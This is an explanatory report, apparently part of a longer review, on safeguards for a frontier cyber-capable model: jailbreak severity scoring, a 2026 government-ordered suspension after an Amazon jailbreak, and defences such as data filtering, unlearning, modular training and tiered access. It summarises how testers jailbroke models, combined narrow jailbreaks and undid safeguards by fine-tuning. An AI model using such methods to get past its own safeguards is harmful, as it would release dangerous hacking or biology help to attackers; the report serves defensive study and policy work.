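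Another problem with capability gain is that the baseline rises with every release. If five models were released in turn, each slightly better at hacking than the last, a jailbreak of any of them would show only a small gain over the previous model. By the fifth release, attackers could do far more than at the start, but no single jailbreak would have received a high score. If a developer is slow to grade a report, a competitor's new model may also lower the score in the meantime.

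Measuring a jailbreak against current tools is still sensible for deciding which one to fix first, because fixing Fable will not stop an attack if the attacker can get the same exploit from a free model. But the attack is just as harmful as it was before the free model existed. A second score against a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI uses in its own policy, would show how much the total danger has grown.

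It is also unclear whether the baseline should include what other companies' poorly protected models can do when jailbroken. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 by random search costs about $58. If everything a jailbroken Grok can do counts as freely available, weak safeguards at one company lower the severity of jailbreaks at every other company. If the baseline includes only what Grok does with its safeguards working, the scale overstates how much a jailbreak of Fable would add for a criminal willing to spend $58.

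Grading jailbreaks one at a time can also hide their combined effect. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* claims that eleven jailbreaks already in the company's catalogue worked on Fable within hours of release. 0DIN sells tools for testing AI security, so it has a commercial interest in finding many jailbreaks, and the number alone does not show whether any of them was serious. But if each independently unblocked a tenth of the hacking tasks in a test set, together they would unblock about 69%, close to FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

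Narrow jailbreaks can also help with different stages of one attack. An attacker might use one to find a flaw in a web server, another to write the exploit and a third to hide the intrusion. Anthropic's draft lets assessors use their judgement to raise the level when jailbreaks combine in this way, but they have to know about all three. Each may have come from a different researcher or be known only to the attacker.

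## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days when the US government restricted who could use it and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. The government acted after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, which Anthropic considered minor. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

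| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells administration officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves a limited return of Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
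| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

### Testing before the launch

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. Its own teams and outside testers, including the US government and AISI, spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that a bug bounty, which rewards outside researchers for finding flaws, ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

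Some testers still got dangerous help from the model. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the testing firm Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days of repeated attempts to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. AISI's jailbreak worked on the version Anthropic released. It took hours to develop for single questions and about two days to extend to malicious actions over several steps, but AISI never got the model to complete a long attack.

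AISI's results were interim and came from a shortened testing period, so its testers might have got further with more time. Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### The directive

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that it had not objected. That changed on the evening of 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' findings. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

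Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. The export-control directive arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no specific reasons. Most public information comes from later remarks by officials, some of them anonymous. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident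 and had dismissed the finding as isolated.

Officials were also worried about China. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. The company was in a court dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

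Anthropic had less choice between fixing and withdrawing the model than Sacks's account suggests. It later took about two weeks to produce a fix, so with 90 minutes left it could only withdraw the model. It may have had more warning than that. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* mentions reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government. But Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted the company.

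### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described that demonstration in its account of 30 June. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic had mentioned only that Fable identified a few minor, already known flaws.

Anthropic had asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, to review Amazon's report. She runs the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the test code contained publicly known flaws and others the researchers had planted. She considers the requests ordinary defensive work, and says the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs. Such scripts are dual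 use, because code that checks whether a flaw is still open may also show an attacker how to trigger it.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts supported it. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models also pose.

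Opus 4.8 is also Fable's fallback model. If Fable's classifiers had caught Amazon's requests, the requests would have gone to Opus, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus refused, the user would have lost nothing, so the jailbreak gave Amazon very little extra capability.

### A minor jailbreak or a warning

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak only reached into Fable's safety margin of probably harmless requests. That fits the evidence about what Amazon obtained, but it doesn't settle what an attacker could have obtained with the same technique. If weaker models can find all the flaws in a test, the test cannot show whether Fable would also have revealed flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find.

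Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement reports no test on harder code. Testers could have settled much of the dispute by giving Fable programs with flaws that only Mythos had been able to find, then counting how many of those flaws Fable reported when they used Amazon's technique.

The argument for treating the jailbreak as a warning depends on what the safeguards blocked. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both test ranges AISI uses to measure hacking ability. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. The government was therefore worried about what a more serious jailbreak of Fable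 could release, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not address that concern.

Amazon's requests also got past Fable's classifiers and the model's own refusal training. Both layers may have let them through because the requests resembled routine repair work, which would make this a common-cause failure.

But AISI's result supports the warning better than Amazon's does. AISI got the launch version to take malicious actions over several steps, whereas Amazon got help with known and planted flaws. Anthropic disclosed AISI's result when it launched the model, so if the government considered any partial jailbreak of a Mythos-level model unacceptable, it already had grounds to object at launch. Amazon's report added little to that case and was a weak reason for an emergency, unless the government had unpublished evidence of misuse.

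### Whether any model could meet the government's standard

How much the government was asking of Anthropic depends on what fix it would have accepted. Sacks said the government wanted Anthropic to fix the particular jailbreak that Amazon had found. Moussouris thought even this was unreasonable, arguing that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making Fable worse at repairing software and checking the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an answer that helps a defender can also help an attacker.

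AISI had jailbroken every model it had tested, which suggests that no current model could meet a standard that required Fable to resist every jailbreak. Anthropic said that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers if regulators applied the same rule to everyone. Moussouris likewise wrote that no company could develop or release a new frontier model under such a rule.

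Stamos organised an open letter calling on the administration to reverse its decision. By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders already use, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs.

The letter is credible on what defenders need, because many of the signers are defenders themselves. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, since Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The signers also claimed that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as the best model in the world at these tasks. The narrower claim that other models could do what Fable did in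 Amazon's tests is easier to defend.

### A restriction on some users that shut out everyone

The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is inside the country, so the order also covered some Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

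The second failure, separate from the jailbreak, was that Anthropic could not tell permitted users from prohibited ones, so it blocked both. Most access control failures instead let in people who should be kept out.

A developer usually can't reliably tell a user's nationality from account information. An internet address may show roughly where someone is, but using it to infer nationality would mistake a French student in Boston for an American and an American in Paris for a French citizen. A business customer may use one API key for thousands of employees. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and at that scale even an accurate check would make many mistakes. In a hypothetical case where Fable had 50 million foreign users and a check wrongly admitted one in 1,000, 50,000 people would still have access in breach of the order.

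A rule based on nationality was also badly suited to the jailbreak, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by limiting Fable to Americans, without fixing the jailbreak. The rule makes more sense as a response to the worry about China, although Anthropic already prohibited access from within China and the order also excluded users in allied countries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable before the shutdown.

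Vetted defenders also lost Mythos 5, although they did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards for them. Anthropic could have kept serving some customers if it had verified their eligibility in advance, which is one reason to design a service so that the developer can withdraw only part of it.

### The repair and its cost

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed suspended. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but restoring it first makes sense if the government trusted those organisations, because Fable 5's safeguards have to work on people nobody has vetted.

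In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it had made significant progress on the government's concerns. O'Brien also quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use new models, without a law, a process or oversight.

To bring back Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to variants of it.

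Testers at the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, judged Fable's safeguards to be very strong. According to Anthropic, their judgment covered both the old safeguards and the new ones, which makes it harder to argue that Fable was unusually easy to misuse when the department acted.

Moussouris was right that the repair would make Fable less useful for ordinary programming, although it did block the technique. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags. A programmer whose request triggers the classifier gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which may be good enough for a simple bug but is more likely to fail on a difficult one. An attacker looking for simple flaws can get much the same help from Opus or another public model, so the new classifier gives little protection against the kind of misuse that Amazon demonstrated.

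Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide on 1 July. Besides drafting the severity scale, it promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. But the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, so earlier access alone would not prevent a similar dispute. The two sides would also have to agree in advance on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and on how much time the developer gets to fix it.

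## Blocking a capability or leaving it out of the model

In June 2026, Anthropic repaired Fable with a new classifier, which left the underlying model as capable as before. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. A critic could argue that one bad failure in such a service could release all of that ability, and that Anthropic should have offered the public a model that never had it.

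The critic argues that a model's capabilities are in its weights, that safeguards block a capability without removing it, and that any safeguard can fail. The critic concludes that if the safeguards fail completely, users get the whole capability.

### Whether a complete failure is likely

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Tools such as web search add to what a model can do, but someone who has the weights can usually connect similar tools to it.

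The second premise is plainly true of classifiers and account checks, which run outside the model. Refusal training changes the weights, so it could remove a capability, but in practice it mostly doesn't. For example, a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 kept more than 90% of its normal score on single questions. The third premise also has good support, since AISI had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested by December 2025.

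The word "completely" is too strong, because most jailbreaks of hosted models release only part of a capability, and some supposed jailbreaks release nothing. Kovacs describes a disputed jailbreak of Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable had not produced some of the outputs, and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Safeguards can fail almost completely in one domain, at least in testing, as AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed. The forum members who reached Mythos Preview didn't need a jailbreak. But in both cases the developer could still cut off access. The developer of a hosted model permanently loses control of all its capabilities only if the weights are stolen or leaked.

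The critic is therefore right about the worst case for a hosted service, but the premises don't show that it is likely. Theft or publication of the weights is different, because it removes every outer layer at once. The remaining protection is whatever the weights themselves lack, and designs differ greatly in this respect:

| Design | What a user gets after beating every outer safeguard | What someone gets by copying the public model's weights | Main cost |
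|---|---|---|---|
| One model behind classifiers | The full capability | The full capability | Blocks some harmless requests |
| The same, with a fallback model | The full capability | The full capability | Gives some harmless requests a weaker answer |
| A separate, weaker public model | The weaker model's capability | The weaker model's capability | The public also loses general ability |
| Unlearning after training | Little, unless the jailbreak recovers it | Most of the capability, after brief fine-tuning | Some damage to related knowledge |
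| Data filtering before training | Whatever the model can work out from other knowledge or from facts in the prompt | The same, until much longer fine-tuning | Vetted users need another model |
| Removable parts | The same as filtering, if the part is off | The same as filtering, if the developer deleted the part from that copy | More complicated training |

### Fallback models and weaker public models

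When Fable's classifiers catch a harmful request, the user gets at most the help that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, can give. The fallback does not limit the damage from requests the classifiers miss, because the full model answers those.

Suppose the strong model can complete 80% of a set of attack tasks and the fallback model 20%, and the classifiers catch 95% of the requests. On average, misusers complete 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23% of the tasks. A fallback that could complete only 10% would reduce this to 13.5%. But someone with a reliable jailbreak completes 80% with either fallback.

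In the same example, refusing every flagged request would reduce the average to 4%. A fallback model gives misusers more help than a refusal would, but it also helps people whose flagged requests were harmless. At Fable's launch, that group included almost everyone with a biology question.

A developer can avoid relying on classifiers in this way by giving the public a weaker model for everything. In April 2026, a week after announcing restricted access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was less capable overall. If every safeguard on Opus 4.7 failed, an attacker would have only Opus 4.7. Less than two months later, with Fable, Anthropic instead gave the public the stronger model and blocked some of its uses.

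Anthropic had also experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. The finished model was weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking but also in other areas, so this comparison cannot show how much the selective reduction achieved. Selective reduction would be very valuable if it worked, because the public could then have a strong model that lacked only the dangerous abilities.

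### Unlearning

The most obvious way to remove a dangerous ability is to train the model as usual and take the ability out afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. RMU, a widely used method, continues training so that the model's internal signals become meaningless on the unwanted subject but stay much the same on others.

Researchers usually test unlearning by fine-tuning the model on the missing subject and measuring how much text it needs to catch up with a model that never lost the knowledge. If a little text is enough, the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the unlearning had only suppressed it.

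In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran this test on small models trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, a model recovered its knowledge of biology within 13 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fine-tuning. Models that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million to 92 million.

Filtering's advantage over RMU may grow with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods on models of up to 1.8 billion weights. As models grew, RMU lost its resistance to fine-tuning faster than filtering did. At the largest size, undoing RMU took about one-thirteenth as much text as undoing the strongest form of filtering.

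Unlearning may still help a hosted service, whose users normally can't fine-tune the model freely. It adds little protection once someone has the weights, which is when the critic's argument is strongest.

### Deep Ignorance

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer can try not to teach it. The fullest public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of only some of them.

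The filter had two stages. The team used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Any training document that contained at least two of the terms went to a classifier, which the team had trained to distinguish risky biology from ordinary biology and general text. The first stage cleared about 91% of documents, so the more compute-intensive classifier had to read only the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

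The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The milder version applied the same rule in the main phase but used the classifier to keep some flagged documents in the final phase, where it removed about 5%. Both versions therefore discarded a lot of harmless text. All the models still trained on 550 billion tokens in total, because the team repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered ones.

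The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological threats. In the public version of this test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

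O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on subjects outside biology, ordinary high-school and college biology, common sense and reading comprehension, and found no overall loss outside biology. They warn, however, that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous subjects. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

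Running 10,000 steps takes little computing power in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, since the set of test questions and documents they used cost its makers over $200,000, though it also covers other subjects. The difficulty of getting such text might stop a lone novice but not a state.

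### Supplying the missing facts

Filtering the training data failed as a safeguard when someone gave the models the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary because they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training.

Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject even when the answer is in the prompt. A model with both protections therefore resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one alone. But none of the defenses the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the facts in the prompt.

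O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the missing paper with a search tool, a person can too, so the model may add little. This is a fair reply when the question is whether the model can repeat a fact, but it is less convincing when a novice has the paper and can't follow it. A much stronger model could explain the method, adapt it to the available equipment and work out why an attempt had failed. The problem is therefore probably worse for a model like Fable than for the models in this study, which were weak even for their size.

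This weakness could also be useful in a hosted service. The developer could use the same filtered model for everyone and give only vetted users a database of the missing material.

The study is also limited because its multiple-choice questions test knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them, and because the filtered models were not trained to act as assistants or agents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

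### Filtering larger models

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering keeps working as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered medical knowledge out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. They removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents, so a news story about a war could stay in the data without its sentence about a disease.

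The researchers measured the slowdown from filtering by comparing the filtered model with an ordinary model trained with just enough computing power to match it at predicting medical text. For the largest model, the ordinary one needed only about 1/7,000 as much computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Discarding whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, probably because a larger unfiltered model learns more from the medical text that the filtered one is not trained on.

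The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not noticeably worse in other subjects. After the same refusal training, the best filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, despite an earlier worry that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it.

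These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a few made the filtering much less effective. Removing more text could compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removed more useful knowledge.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found filtering the training data to be ineffective for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. They suspect that success depends on the details of how the filtering is done, which developers rarely publish. They also report that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within them.

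### Knowledge in removable parts

Data filtering leaves the same gaps in the model for every user, so a developer that wants to give biologists the filtered knowledge but keep it from the public has to train a second model. Researchers have therefore tried to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network that the developer can switch off or delete.

The general technique is gradient routing. During training, a model makes many small adjustments to its weights, and a gradient is the signal that determines how each weight should change. Gradient routing controls which weights each piece of text can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology, they proceeded as follows:

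1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, at most about 3% of its components.
2. When the model read text labelled as biology, only the reserved part could change.
3. When it read text that was clearly about something else, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. When the label was uncertain, the whole network could change.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

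In a model with 254 million weights, fine-tuning took 350 steps to recover the biology knowledge after either this method or strict data filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. Training with this method took about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

The main advantage is that the method tolerates missing labels. The team trained another model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to a reserved part of the network. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The rest of the network still learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part. With filtering, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled text.

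In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each subject. They trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The developer can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Data filtering needs a separate run for each version, so the team needed five runs for the five versions it compared.

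Roland and colleagues score each version by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on a subject equally well. A score of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0 means the model has learned nothing useful. When the team labelled only half of the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to remove, and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM was clearly better, but its score was still far from 0. Some of what remains is probably general knowledge of language, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

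In models of up to 5 billion weights, this time with complete labels, GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering, and both methods removed more knowledge as the models grew. However, the team trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. When it tried to recover the missing knowledge, it also fine-tuned the models on only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The test is good evidence that removing a module does more than unlearning, but weak evidence about whether it would stop a determined attacker.

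With a method like this, Anthropic could still train one model for both Fable and Mythos, but the two would differ in the network itself. If a module was off for a user's account, that user couldn't get an answer from it however they worded the request. A thief with a vetted user's password could still use the module, and so could anyone who copied the complete weights. To protect a published model, the developer would have to delete the module before releasing the files.

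### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Tamper-resistant training typically simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack achieves little. If this worked, a developer could publish a model that keeps refusing dangerous requests even after someone tries to retrain it.

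Defences against tampering have so far done badly against serious attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. They rated answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

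TAR, the defence that helped most, lowered one model's worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before anyone had attacked the model, TAR had already lowered its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 45% to 18%. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models themselves, and none withstood all the attacks. Some worked against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but under the strong attack the score was at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. This helps to explain why such defences look better in the papers that introduce them. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the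 best methods last only several hundred.

The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*, whose 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the models. O'Brien and colleagues themselves expect that better attacks exist. Hossain and colleagues' results don't settle how filtering would fare, because they tested whether models keep refusing, not whether they lack knowledge. But other teams have also found filtering much harder to undo than unlearning, so that finding is more reliable than the exact number of steps.

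*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a new way to weaken the signal that fine-tuning depends on. The method trains a trial copy of the model to find which units matter for learning the forbidden skill. It then discards the copy and retrains the original so that those units hardly respond to further training.

This works because of the shape of the function φ that each unit applies to its input u. The gradient through the unit includes the slope φ′(u), which approaches zero as u becomes very negative, so the method pushes u far in that direction. The weights that feed the unit then get almost no gradient during fine-tuning. However, the effect covers only selected units in the model as released, and an attacker may find settings that avoid them. A convincing test would need to search for the worst case, as Hossain and colleagues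 did.

### Skills that are hard to leave out

Every method of leaving knowledge out of a model assumes that a dangerous ability comes from identifiable text, but a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing material from what remains. For example, Anthropic's newest models can predict the assembly of a virus's shell without explicit training for that task. A filter that removed only descriptions of the task would probably not have removed the skill. The models were presumably trained on plenty of biology, however, so this does not show that they could rebuild a whole field from unrelated knowledge.

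Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that filtering could become less effective above a certain model size, because very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses or from a few examples in the prompt. They argue that filtering would still be useful because the model would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which would give classifiers more text to check. This helps only if the developer hosts the model and the model writes out its reasoning.

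Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge, because attackers and defenders need the same understanding of code. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't solve this problem. Roland and colleagues trained the module on cybersecurity research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers without the module. Knowledge of general programming stayed in the main network. The experiment shows that a developer can separate cybersecurity literature from other text, but not that the remaining model would be bad at finding flaws. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

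For a model like Fable, leaving knowledge out looks more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because most customers could do without detailed virology, while those who buy a model for coding need it to understand code. A developer could filter out the biology and still depend on classifiers for cyber requests.

Filtering is also less flexible than a classifier. When Fable's biology classifier blocked too much, Anthropic could replace it. If the company had left the same material out of training, it would have had to train the model on more biology. Rathi and Radford found that a model regains much of the missing knowledge early in such training, so a developer with the right data might need fairly little of it. The same would be true for someone who stole the model and had that data.

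Biologists who design vaccines would still need the knowledge filtered out of the model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer would then have to run and protect both models. People who jailbreak the public model would no longer get the dangerous knowledge, but someone with a stolen account could still get it from the other model, and anyone who copied that model's weights would have all of it.

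## Forms of graduated access and how they work today

Graduated access means giving out a capability in steps, which can depend on time, the user or the function. For example, a developer might offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users.

In a staged release, a small group gets the capability first and wider groups get it later. A developer might let hospital security teams use a new model in April and open it to everyone in July. Tiered access gives vetted users more of the capability than other people have at the same time. A vetted security engineer gets a working exploit from Mythos, while a member of the public who asks Fable for one gets an answer from a weaker model. Restriction by function, or by interface, prevents the user from prompting the model at all. For example, the engineer gives a scanning product her web server's code, a model checks it in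 the background, and she receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs.

Anthropic has combined all three in its handling of Mythos. In April 2026 it began a staged release through Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, initially about 40 according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this was meant to give the group time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable's launch in June added a public tier with more safeguards. In August, Anthropic added a restriction by function when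 it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code.

### Earlier approaches

In an early example of staged release, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The smallest came out in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Because each stage put weights online, OpenAI could not undo a release, though it could delay the next one.

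Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers keep control of a model and let people use it without handing it over. The developer would have to restrict what users could do and stop them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. For Fable, classifiers restrict use, and weight security does much to prevent modification and reverse-engineering.

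Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out a scale of six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. The access programmes of 2026 mostly stay within the hosted part of this scale and vary their terms by user.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February to stop its safeguards from blocking so much legitimate security work, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company relaxed those safeguards for people who verified their identity, and invited some security teams to request more permissive models.

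By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for objective and increasingly automated checks, because the company did not think anyone should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI also added higher tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code. The US and UK government testing institutes also received this model to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

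OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of how the access levels differ. A user asks for a program that exploits a publicly known flaw. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the defender then asks for a test against a live server, GPT-5.5 refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

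In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of Daybreak, its suite of security products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research, and gives access to specialised cyber models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models responded to requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login:

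| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

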